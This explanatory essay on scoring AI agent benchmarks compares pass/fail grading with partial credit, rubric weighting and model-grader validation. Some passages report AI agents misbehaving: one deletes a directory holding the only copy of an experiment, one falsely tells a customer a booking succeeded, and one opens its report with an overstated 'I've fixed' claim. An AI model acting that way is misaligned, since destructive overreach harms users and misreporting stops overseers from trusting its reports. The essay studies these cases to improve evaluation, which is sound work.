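Other benchmarks show similar gaps. On the 140 tasks in *MacAgentBench* (2026) that use several Mac applications, the 72-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of the UI-TARS model each passed 1.4%, but their partial-credit scores were 12.9% and 8.9%. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of a model and agent software on 82 tasks typical of a research intern. On the tasks they failed, the combinations still met between 52% and 66% of the individual test criteria on average.

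The two scores in that benchmark can also rank combinations differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the Claude Code software passed 52.4% of tasks and met 82.8% of the criteria. Qwen 3.6 Plus in the Hermes software passed more tasks, 61.4%, but met fewer criteria, 80.5%.

A failed attempt that meets most criteria may still not achieve the task's main purpose. In one research task, agents had to review a paper whose reported numbers all ended in the same digit, a sign that the results were probably fabricated. Most agents found minor flaws but missed the fabrication, so an editor relying on their reviews would have accepted false data. Wang and colleagues use pass/fail for their main results partly because an incomplete set of tests could lead to misjudging an agent that takes an unexpected but valid route.

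How much progress pass/fail scores hide also depends on the tasks and the scoring rule. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, four models made 1,600 attempts. Only 130, about 8%, received a partial score, while 812 received zero and 658 received full marks. An attempt that fails a mandatory requirement can receive zero, as happened in all 32 attempts at one task that required checking a company's capacity to pay its suppliers. In the study by Khanal and colleagues, the mean partial-credit score was only 5 to 10 points above the pass rate at every task length. Partial credit changes the overall results on tasks like these much less than in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench.

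### When the best agents are tied

Hidden progress is mainly a problem when most attempts fail, but when most pass, the leading systems become hard to tell apart. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong and colleagues re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks and sorted the agents into tiers, starting a new tier only when an agent was significantly worse than the leader of the current one.

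The ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified scored within 3.6 percentage points of each other. None of the 45 possible pairs differed significantly, so the ten formed a single tier. The statistical test could usually detect a difference of about 6.3 points, but the largest gap between agents next to each other in the ranking was 1.4 points. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, also formed one tier, and the top ten on the desktop benchmark OSWorld-Verified formed two.

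Checker errors can also obscure which of two closely ranked agents is better. Neighbouring agents in the SWE-bench Verified ranking were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, while the effect of wrongly accepted patches varied between agents by about 2 points. Dong and colleagues corrected the scores using the stronger tests from the SWE-ABS audit. This reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied, but removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. The exact order of neighbours was mostly noise both before and after the correction.

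Among the top 30 agents, the correction cut the number that were statistically level with the leader from 23 to 5. Better tests could therefore identify a leading group, though they couldn't rank the agents within it. More tasks or repeated attempts would also help separate the agents, so these ties alone don't prove that a benchmark needs partial credit. Until it has enough data, a leaderboard should show tiers rather than individual ranks.

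### What a pass leaves out

Pass/fail grading gives the same score to a result that barely meets the requirement and one that far exceeds it. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to speed up a slow database query. The test measures how long the new query takes, compares the time with a threshold and then discards the measurement.

This cap can create ties, as it did on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. When Dong and colleagues passed any result that matched or beat the median human's, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten formed one tier. The contest scores separated the same runs into three tiers because nearly half of the runs beat the median human by varying amounts.

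Ordinary partial credit does not solve this problem, because it also stops at full marks. Dong and colleagues therefore compared pass/fail with two graded scores, one capped at a reference result and one that continues beyond it. The table shows how many tiers each score produced among the top ten models, or among seven models for SWE-fficiency.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass/fail | Graded, capped | Graded, with room above |
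|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software projects) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR (tasks timed on people) | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | Not available |

Allowing scores above the reference helped on ALE-Bench and AlgoTune, where many runs had reached it. On MLE-bench, pass/fail grading separated systems into more tiers than either graded score did. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the competition metrics, which sometimes produce extreme values that blur the comparison. On SWE-fficiency, pass/fail grading produced four tiers, while the benchmark's own continuous score produced only one. That score is a harmonic mean, a kind of average that a few failed tasks can dominate. A continuous score can therefore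 rank systems less well than pass/fail grading does if it is averaged poorly.

Their proposed score compares a measured quantity J, such as a speedup, with a baseline and a reference:

score = log(J / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

The score cannot go below 0 or above 3, and a run that fails the basic correctness check gets 0. If the reference solution is four times as fast as the baseline, a result twice as fast as the baseline gets 0.5, one four times as fast gets 1 and one 16 times as fast gets 2. The upper limit stops a single very fast result from dominating the average.

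Raising the pass mark is simpler than using a graded score, but it reveals differences among some models while hiding them among others. When Dong and colleagues required ALE-Bench models to match the contest winner, the ten best recent models split into two tiers, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every contest. A graded score could rank both the recent and the older models.

This approach works only where the task has a quantity to measure. Dong and colleagues found such a quantity in the tests for 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, and none in samples from three other benchmarks. They re-ran 13 of these tasks with four models and recorded the measurements. Three of the models tied on pass/fail. On a task about optimising a financial portfolio, every run by these three passed, but Claude Opus 5's median result was 10.9 times as fast as the baseline, compared with 1.3 times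 for the other two. With only three attempts per task, such differences are better evidence about individual tasks than about which model is better overall.

Passing runs can also differ in how much damage they do. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project built successfully, so the checker recorded a pass. Neither a higher pass mark nor credit for speed would detect this, because the test doesn't measure such damage.

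### Why less noise does not guarantee a better ranking

One argument for graded scores is that they are less noisy. Among all scores between 0 and 1 with a given mean m, pass/fail scores do have the largest variance. For any x between 0 and 1, x² is at most x, so the average of x² is at most m. The variance is the average of x² minus m², which gives

variance ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m)

For a given mean, scores between 0 and 1 have the highest possible variance only if every score is 0 or 1. At a mean of 0.5, pass/fail scores have a variance of 0.25, while graded scores with a standard deviation of 0.3 have a variance of 0.09. Thirty-six graded tasks would then estimate the mean as precisely as 100 pass/fail tasks.

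But how reliably we can rank two systems depends on the gap between their scores as well as the noise, and partial credit can shrink both. If every failed attempt scored 0.6 instead of 0, the gaps between systems and the noise would both shrink to 40% of their former size. The scores would look more precise, but they would separate the systems exactly as well as before.

Partial credit can even make two systems harder to tell apart. Suppose system A passes 60 of 100 tasks and system B passes 40, and their results are independent. Under partial credit, A's failures each score 0.55 and B's each score 0.65, perhaps because B often completes the easy parts and then stops. The means are then 0.82 for A and 0.79 for B. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 3, while its standard error shrinks only from 6.9 points to 2.8. The gap is therefore about 2.9 standard errors under pass/fail, which is unlikely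 to be chance, but only about 1.1 under partial credit.

Graded scores improve a ranking when differences among failures, or among passes, reflect the ability the test is meant to measure. They clearly help when no system passes anything, as long as some systems really get further than others. On MLE-bench, the medals already separated the systems, and the finer measurements added more noise than information. Before choosing a score, benchmark builders can check whether graded scores help by grading the same runs both ways and comparing how many systems each method separates.

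### When training has nothing to learn from

In training, ties can remove the reward signal altogether. A common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several attempts at each problem and compares their rewards. The training value of attempt i, called its advantage, is

advantage = (reward of attempt i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Developers usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight attempts passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The passing attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65, and each failing attempt gets about −0.38.

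If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The model then learns nothing from these attempts, even if one completed 19 of 20 steps and another completed none. The same happens when all eight pass, so pass/fail rewards also provide no signal for improving the model's solutions to a problem it always solves.

On long tasks, most groups of attempts can contain no pass. With 20 independent steps and a 0.80 chance of getting each one right, 91% of groups of eight attempts contain no pass. The share falls to 35% at 0.90 and 3% at 0.95. At 0.99, about 20% of groups contain only passes, so some of the signal disappears again. Larger groups help but use more computing power. At 0.80, even 64 attempts per problem would leave 48% of groups without a pass.

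Developers can choose easier problems or break a hard one into shorter tasks. They can also reward completed checkpoints. Eight failed attempts might then receive different scores between 0.1 and 0.9, so training can favor the ones that got further.

Partial rewards carry their own risk, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between scores. If seven attempts score 0.50 and one scores 0.55, the last one gets an advantage of about 2.65, the same as a single pass would get alongside seven complete failures. A checkpoint that wrongly awards 0.05 can therefore affect training as much as the model's first real success.

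## Dividing a task into parts and giving partial credit

The partial credit an attempt earns depends on choices the test's designer makes before any system tries the task. In the sales example, attempt B can score 0.8, 0.5 or 0, depending on how much the final report counts and whether a wrong interval automatically means a score of 0.

### From a list of parts to a score

Designing a partial-credit score takes six steps:

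1. List the parts of the task as results that a program or a person can inspect, such as "the cleaned file has no duplicate orders".
2. Write a check for each part, and confirm that a reference solution passes them all.
3. Choose the weights.
4. Mark any part whose failure should reduce the whole score to zero.
5. Decide how to average scores across attempts and tasks.
6. Report the full-pass rate beside the mean score.

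The last step matters because a mean score of 0.5 can come from ten half-finished attempts, or from five perfect ones and five that earned no credit.

The usual formula, which Li and colleagues use in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, is a weighted average:

score = (w_1 × r_1 + … + w_K × r_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K)

Here r_k is the result of checkpoint k, between 0 and 1, and w_k is its weight. Li and colleagues make the weights equal by default and give the final goal more weight where the task needs it. If a fatal part fails, the score is 0 whatever the formula gives.

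The table applies three rules to the two attempts at the sales task. Attempt A never opened the file, and attempt B did everything correctly except report the right interval.

| Scoring rule | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| All five parts count equally | 0 | 0.8 |
| The report counts four times as much as each other part | 0 | 0.5 |
| Equal weights, but a wrong interval is fatal | 0 | 0 |

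Under the second rule, B earns 4 of 8 points. The first rule suits the engineer who wants to repair the system, and the third suits the manager who sets prices from the report. Each fatal part also brings back some of the ties that partial credit removes, so the list of fatal parts should be short.

Designers also have to decide whether an early mistake should count against later steps. Suppose a third attempt wrongly deletes a tenth of the valid records during cleaning but does everything else correctly. If the later checks compare its numbers with the reference, they all fail and the attempt scores 0.2. If they recompute the right answer from the attempt's own cleaned file, only the cleaning check fails and it scores 0.8. The stricter method is better for deciding whether the output is usable, and the more lenient one is better for finding which skill is missing.

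### Three kinds of checkpoint

Li and colleagues use three kinds of checkpoint. A binary checkpoint gives 1 or 0, depending, for example, on whether a program passes all its tests. Like any pass/fail check, it can produce false passes and false fails.

A continuous checkpoint gives full credit within some tolerance and less as the error grows. In the sales task, it might give 1 for an error of up to 0.1 percentage points, 0 for an error of 1.1 points or more, and a proportional amount in between. An error of 0.6 points would then earn (1.1 − 0.6) / (1.1 − 0.1) = 0.5. Partial credit of this kind makes sense only if a closer answer is more useful, so it wouldn't suit a task like recovering a password, where an answer with one wrong character is no better than a random one.

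The third kind applies to tasks made up of repeated episodes, such as the levels of a game or a series of similar audits. An agent that succeeds on 12 of 20 levels gets 0.6. The score measures reliability within one task, and a single lucky success adds only 0.05.

The benchmark's pass mark of 0.95 allows for scores from continuous checkpoints, which may stop just short of 1. But it also lets an attempt at a task with many parts pass after failing an essential one. If a task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints, an attempt that fails only one scores 0.963. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes the successor benchmark, reports results for both the 0.95 threshold and a perfect score. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.95 on 37 of the 77 tasks and a perfect score on 33.

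### Weights and PaperBench's rubric tree

When all checkpoints have equal weight, splitting a step into more checkpoints makes that step count for more. If the designer of the sales task splits "load the file" into four smaller checks, loading becomes half of the score (4 of 8 checks). Attempt B's score then rises from 0.8 to 0.875, even though the attempt hasn't changed.

A tree of requirements avoids this problem. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example. It is an OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper has its own rubric, which starts with a general requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. The rubric divides this into the individual contributions, then the experiments behind each one, and so on down to single pass/fail items. The designers kept dividing until an expert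 who knew the paper could check each item in under 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 items in total.

A model grader judges each item, and each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. An item's weight in the final score is therefore its own weight share multiplied by the shares of the levels above it. If a contribution has half of the paper's weight, one experiment has 40% of that contribution's weight, and the experiment has four equally weighted items, each item is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05 of the final score. Splitting one of those items into ten smaller ones would not change the weights in the rest of the tree.

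Starace and colleagues chose the weights by hand, according to how important each requirement is to the paper, which may differ from how hard it is to implement. Each rubric took several weeks to write with one of the paper's authors. Few teams would have time to do this for every test, but the resulting weights are better justified than a benchmark designer's guess.

Some items check whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match those in the paper. To judge the last two types, the benchmark runs the agent's code again on a fresh machine, and a submission without a script for this gets 0 on all items of those two types. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that matching results would be enough to define a replication. They added the other two types so that scores could rise gradually as agents improved.

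That decision affects what a middling score means, because an agent can earn credit for plausible code that never produces a result. A cheaper version of PaperBench grades only the code items. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, scored 43.4% on it, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.48, so o1's score for code was a weak predictor of how well it replicated a paper.

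The way scores are averaged across tasks also affects how much each task counts. PaperBench averages over papers, so each paper counts equally even though the largest rubric has 2,551 nodes and the smallest 94. *T1* (2026), which describes the training of an agent for command-line work, instead bases the reward on the absolute number of checks passed, so that harder tasks provide more of the training signal. An agent that passes all 10 checks on one task and 20 of 100 on another scores 60% when averaging by task, but it has passed only 27% of all the checks. Counting checks is reasonable if tasks with more checks are harder. Otherwise it gives some tasks more weight only because their tests were written more thoroughly.

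### Scoring the final state in OSWorld 2.0

The original OSWorld used pass/fail grades for desktop tasks that typically take a person about two minutes. The 108 tasks in its successor take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using a policy document, emailed receipts, bank records and an earlier report. A new email can change the task while the agent is working.

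*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) gives each task an average of 27.25 checkpoints because pass/fail grades hide too much progress on its long tasks. Most checkpoints are programs that inspect files and records, and model graders account for 11.53% of the total score. Two people complete each task and check that the checkpoints cover the main work and have balanced weights.

The checks run on the final state of the computer and ignore the order of the work. An agent that fills in the claim form before collecting the receipts loses no points if everything is right at the end. However, an agent gets no credit for correct work that it later overwrites, and the final score doesn't show that this happened. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 addresses this by grading each run every 30 minutes for three hours. These extra grades also show that 42% of successful runs reached the pass mark only after the first hour,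 so a one-hour limit would have hidden those successes.

OSWorld 2.0 still uses the full-pass rate as its main result and reports the partial score next to it. The table shows the three configurations that could take several actions per step.

| Model | Full-pass rate | Mean partial score | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 224,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 150,000 |
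| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 37,100 |

*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that extra computing at test time raises partial credit but not completion, but these figures don't support that. Opus 4.8 used six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5, and its partial score was about 10% higher, while its full-pass rate was more than 50% higher. The comparison is also between different models, so it can't isolate the effect of the extra tokens. With only 108 tasks, even the gap in full-pass rates could be due to chance.

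The results by task length are a better argument for reporting both scores. None of the models compared completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, though their partial scores on those tasks stayed high. The full-pass rate therefore can't distinguish between the models on tasks of that length.

### When the two scores disagree

*ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the mean partial score and full-pass rate of seven models on 362 office tasks, many of which begin with someone else's half-finished work. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest mean partial score, 0.824, but ranked fourth on full passes with 40.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest full-pass rate, 45.3%, but ranked fifth on mean partial score with 0.787.

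The overall gap in full passes is small enough to be chance. The two measures disagree more clearly on tasks that require the agent to repair a fault in the existing setup. On these, GPT-5.3-Codex earned more partial credit than Opus 4.6 (0.68 vs. 0.50) but fully passed fewer tasks (13.0% vs. 29.3%). The published percentages imply 92 such tasks, of which GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 and Opus 4.6 passed 27. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but all 92 tasks come from two templates, so the result may not extend to other kinds of repair.

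This pattern is useful to developers. GPT-5.3-Codex often completes most of a repair but misses the last operation, so checking its own work at the end might help it more than better planning would. Someone choosing an agent to make repairs unsupervised should pay more attention to the full-pass rate.

Some of the partial credit in ClawForge may also be easy to earn. In one task, an agent has to finish preparing for a software release in Berlin. The checks include whether the agent has kept an existing to-do item, avoided creating a duplicate, written a handoff file and added a missing calendar entry. An agent that did nothing would pass the first two, and would score 0.5 if these four checks were the whole test and had equal weights. Conditions like "don't delete this" work better as fatal parts or deductions than as parts that earn credit.

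### Steps completed as an early warning

Partial credit is especially valuable in tests of dangerous capabilities. A pass rate of zero can look reassuring even when a model is close to succeeding and people may have little time to prepare.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks in simulated networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI scores each model by the average number of steps it completes. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

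Under pass/fail grading, Opus 4.6 would have scored 0 out of 10. Ten failures are weak evidence that a model can't do a task, because a model with a 26% chance of finishing on each attempt would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, which showed that it could already get halfway.

However, an average can obscure the difference between complete and partial attempts. Mythos Preview's three complete attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged only about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6. The main difference between the models was that Mythos Preview sometimes completed every step. An attacker can try again, and with a 30% chance of success per attempt, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Results from tests of dangerous capabilities should therefore include the best attempt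 and the number of complete attempts as well as the average.

A score of zero can also go out of date quickly. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

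Counting steps also lets evaluators compare models that never finish. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. AISI cautions that the step count alone doesn't show why a model stalls. The model may lack the skill for one step or be unable to sustain a long plan.

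A model that lacks one skill might finish the task soon after acquiring it, or with help from a person who has it. Steps also vary in difficulty, so a model that completes 24 of 32 is not necessarily three quarters of the way to finishing. The count also depends on the token budget. AISI found that models kept advancing as it raised the budget, up to the limit of 100 million tokens. A step count can justify further investigation, but it is a poor basis for predicting when a model will first finish the task.

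Some tests are hard to divide into steps in advance. The designers of Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulation so far, did not plant a route for an attacker to follow, so they could not simply count progress along one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate alone would have given no warning of this change.

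### The case for strict passing

Partial credit can reward half-finished work that isn't useful. In one ClawForge task, an agent has to remove an outdated next step from a team's task board, create the correct one and add a matching calendar entry. If it adds the new step without removing the old one, the team has two conflicting instructions, and if it only removes the old step, the team has none. Either result could earn partial credit despite leaving the board in a confusing state. The best model fully passed only about 17% of tasks of this type.

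Progress on the requested work can also cause harm. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes how an agent might upload a project to a shared code server as instructed and expose a secret access key stored in one of the files. The upload completes part of the task, but the user would have been better off if the agent had failed earlier. The benchmark checks for such side effects separately on some of its tasks.

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) applies the strict view most deliberately. The benchmark has 60 software tasks written by senior engineers, with 1,287 criteria that the agent never sees. Ninety of the criteria only give extra credit, and each of the others has one of four severity levels. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the top two levels, crux and critical, and a "partial" rating on any of these counts as a miss. The benchmark also calculates a partial-credit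 score weighted by severity, but the public leaderboard ranks models by full passes. As of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 52.2%.

Heiner and colleagues chose this rule because one confident false claim can make the rest of a coworker's work hard to trust. One task was to make the fraud labels in a training dataset trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it opened its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained, and it failed. Sonnet's report described the one bug it had fixed, the checks it had added to reveal the remaining problems, and what it couldn't fix without the actual data. A user who believed Opus's report might have trained a fraud detector on bad labels.

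Some of the required criteria cover things that the user never asked for. In another task, the user asks the agent to correct a typo in a configuration file, but deploying the correction could replace the load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. An agent that fixes the typo without mentioning this has done what the user asked but left them unaware of the risk. More than half of the crux and critical criteria (203 of 374) test something other than whether the code works.

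The rule is less strict than it first appears, because those 374 criteria are only 29% of the total, and an attempt can miss all of the others and still pass. In effect, sudo L7 treats the 374 as fatal and leaves the rest out of the ranking. A partial-credit score can have fatal parts too, so supporters of partial credit would disagree with this approach mainly over how to treat the remaining criteria.

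Supporters of partial credit can reply that the strict ranking barely distinguishes the weaker models. Thirteen of the 19 models on the leaderboard pass between 9.4% and 18.9% of attempts, and none of the differences among them is clearly larger than chance could produce. Partial credit might separate these models, or it might add noise, as it did on some of the benchmarks that Dong and colleagues re-scored. The leaderboard publishes only one pass rate per model, so outsiders can't check which it would do.

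Li and colleagues expect near-misses to reveal improvement before full passes do, much as AISI's step counts showed how far models could get before any had finished. That is a good reason to measure partial progress, but not to treat unfinished work as usable. Full passes should decide the ranking when people will rely on the output without checking it, but the partial score deserves more attention when a person will finish the work or a developer is looking for the next thing to fix.

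Benchmark builders can settle this after they run the test. The model grader in sudo L7 judges each criterion without being given its severity, and the benchmark stores every verdict, so Heiner and colleagues can re-score old attempts under a different rule. If the benchmark stored only a 1 or 0 for each attempt, they would have to grade the attempts again.

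## Testing whether partial credit was earned

Partial credit can overstate what an agent achieved, and a mean score alone doesn't show this. An agent may earn points for a step it later undoes, or earn most of its points on parts of the task that nearly any system can complete. Designers can test a scoring rule for both problems. If a language model does the grading, they need to test the grader too.

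### Credit for work that the agent later undid

Suppose an agent in the sales task removes the duplicate orders, fits the model and then reloads the raw file by mistake, which brings the duplicates back. A program that checks the file after every action could still give credit for the cleaning, but one that checks only at the end would not.

Let c_t be the share of the task's conditions that hold after action t, and let T be the last action. The two rules are then

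best-state score = the largest of c_1, c_2, …, c_T

final-state score = c_T

These rules are hard to test because a run with a higher score may have achieved more. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) therefore compares pairs of runs that end with the same conditions met, and with the agent responsible for the same ones. If one run in a pair scores higher, it didn't earn the difference. In the paper's worked example, both runs end with two of three conditions met, but one had briefly met all three. The best-state rule gives that run a score of 1 and the other 0.67, while the final-state rule gives both 0.67.

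The benchmark has 18 held-out tasks in which agents create, change and delete records. Each task has three to five conditions. Fifteen of the tasks produced a matching pair. A second test, on 14 tasks, undid some of the completed work in a partly finished run and checked whether the score fell.

| Scoring method | Average extra credit | Reversals detected | Average error on 18 unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
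| Best state | 0.252 | 0 of 14 | 0 |
| Final state | 0 | 14 of 14 | 0 |
| Model grader (DeepSeek) | 0.022 | 10 of 14 | 0.036 |
| Model grader (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.017 | 12 of 14 | 0.041 |
| Pass/fail | 0 | Not reported | 0.540 |

The best-state rule's extra credit has a 95% confidence interval of 0.154 to 0.351, and in one pair it reached 0.6. However, the rule made no errors on the 18 unfinished runs because none of them lost progress, so a designer who tested it only on runs like these would not find the problem.

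Several of the other results follow from the test's design. Yang and colleagues matched the pairs on the conditions that the final-state rule counts, so that rule could not give extra credit. A reversal is a drop in that count, so the final-state rule had to detect every reversal and the best-state rule had to miss them all. Pass/fail has an error of 0.54 because it gives every unfinished run 0, and these runs had completed 54% of their conditions on average. The informative results are the size of the best-state rule's extra credit and the performance of the two model graders, which gave little extra credit but missed some reversals. The setting is small and artificial, and the study doesn't estimate how often agents undo their own work in practice.

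Final-state scoring suits conditions that must still hold when the agent stops, such as a correct account balance. It is less suitable for events. In AISI's simulated cyberattacks, an attacker that has copied secret data has done the damage, even if it later loses access to the network. Designers should therefore choose the scoring rule separately for each checkpoint. To test a rule, they can undo one part of a successful run and score it again. If that part has to hold at the end and the score doesn't fall, the rule needs fixing.

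### Points that come from easy items

A partial score can also be misleading when most of its points come from the easiest items. Starace and colleagues report that on PaperBench, OpenAI's o1 earned 43.3% of the credit for writing code, 4.5% for running it successfully and 0.0% for matching the original paper's results. Someone who saw only its overall score of 24.4% might think o1 had reproduced about a quarter of the findings, when it had reproduced essentially none.

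The later stages were hard for people too. On three of the papers, the best attempts by machine-learning PhDs scored 72.4%, 20.4% and 8.9% on the same three types of item. o1 is now two years old, but any rubric that gives a lot of weight to easy work can have the same problem.

The simplest remedy is to report a separate score for each type of item. Designers can also remove items that every system passes, since these raise all the scores without helping to tell the systems apart. A developer may still want to keep them as regression tests.

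Another test is to score an agent that does nothing. *Bank-World* includes this test for all 50 of its banking tasks. On 45 of them, a failed mandatory requirement brings the score to 0. On the other five, the scoring formula guarantees only that the score stays below a limit, which ranges from 0.67 to 0.90. The model grader never judged these five cases, so the idle agent's actual scores on them are unknown.

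### Graders that accept a confident claim

Agents tend to finish with a confident summary, and a model grader that reads the transcript may accept it as proof that the task was done. Similarly, a correct final answer can lead a grader to credit faulty reasoning.

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 62 customer-service runs from τ-bench, whose database check supplied the reference verdicts. A 7-billion-parameter model graded every run twice, once with a generic rubric and once with one produced by the paper's method, RubricForge. RubricForge shows a model the training runs that the grader misjudged, along with the correct verdicts, and asks it to improve the rubric. The table shows how many failed runs the grader accepted as successes.

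| Domain | Failed runs | Accepted with the generic rubric | Accepted with the RubricForge rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 36 | 2 (5.6%) | 2 (5.6%) |
| Airline | 16 | 7 (43.8%) | 4 (25.0%) |
| Total | 52 | 9 (17.3%) | 6 (11.5%) |

The improvement, from 9 to 6, is a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as "about half". The whole difference comes from three airline runs. If the two rubrics were equally good, three differences would still all go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

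The difference between the domains is much less likely to be chance. With the generic rubric, the grader accepted 17.3% of failed runs overall, but nearly half of the failed airline runs and very few of the failed retail ones. In one airline run, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amount didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. With the generic rubric, the grader passed this run with high confidence.

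Other benchmarks with different graders report the same tendency. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests the values that agents act on, the grader and human experts gave the same score on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. In the most common disagreement, the experts gave a partly met criterion 1 out of 2 and the grader gave it 2. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, also found that its grader's main error was passing items that people failed. The paper states that leniency is preferable to strictness in a benchmark meant to rank models.

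But leniency can change a ranking if some systems partly meet more criteria than others. Suppose system A fully meets 70% of the criteria and partly meets 10%, while system B fully meets 50% and partly meets 40%. If a partly met criterion is worth half a point, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.70. A grader that gives full credit for half of the partly met criteria would raise A to 0.775 and B to 0.80, which puts B first.

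### Comparing a grader with experts

Validating a model grader means having people grade some of the same work. A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a sample that covers every score band, type of task and system.
2. Ask at least two experts to grade it independently, using the grader's rubric and evidence but without seeing its scores or the names of the systems.
3. Measure how often the experts agree with one another.
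4. Compare the grader with the experts, using a measure such as kappa or F1.
5. Calculate the grader's average error in each score band and for each type of item, keeping track of whether it is too high or too low.
6. Repeat the comparison after any change to the grading model, its prompt or the rubric.

Sampling by score band matters because a random sample may contain few half-finished attempts, which are often the hardest to grade. *Agent-ValueBench* selected 100 runs based partly on the grader's score band, and three psychologists scored each run. An overall error rate calculated from such a sample should weight each band by its share of all runs.

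Simple agreement can make a poor grader look good when most attempts fail. The table shows the verdicts Quinn and colleagues' grader gave using the generic rubric.

| | Reference: pass | Reference: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 2 | 9 |
| Grader: fail | 8 | 43 |

The grader matched the reference on 45 of 62 runs, or 72.6%. But it passed 17.7% of all runs and the reference passed 16.1%. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a run 2.9% of the time (0.177 × 0.161) and both would fail it 69.0% of the time (0.823 × 0.839), for a chance agreement of 71.9%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the real agreement exceeds this:

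kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.726 − 0.719) / (1 − 0.719), or about 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A grader that failed every run would agree with the reference 83.9% of the time and have a kappa of 0. The RubricForge rubric raised kappa only to 0.09, so neither rubric made this small model a useful grader. The grader may have been right to reject some of the eight successes, though, because τ-bench's own check passes agents that do nothing on impossible requests.

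A grader's kappa is easier to interpret alongside the kappa between people. In *BLUEX v2*, two reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 rubric items, with a kappa of 0.82. The grader agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% of items (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87.0% (kappa 0.64), so it agreed with each reviewer less than they agreed with each other. The graders in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) did better, with kappas between 0.77 and 0.84 on three kinds of judgment, each within the range for pairs of human experts. For the one kind of judgment made on a graded scale, the benchmark used weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

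*PAST-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, shows that a model grader can be much worse than people at scoring partial credit. Two people scored 48 samples, and their scores were within 0.25 of each other on 97.9% of them. The model grader's scores were within 0.25 of their average on only 68.8%. Individual scores from such a grader are too rough to rely on, though averages over many runs may still be useful if the errors don't favor one system.

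### What separate tests of graders found

PaperBench has its own test for graders. Experts graded replication attempts for five papers item by item, and Starace and colleagues compared several models with them. They used F1, which combines the share of the grader's passes that are right with the share of real passes it finds:

F1 = 2 × correct passes / (2 × correct passes + false passes + false fails)

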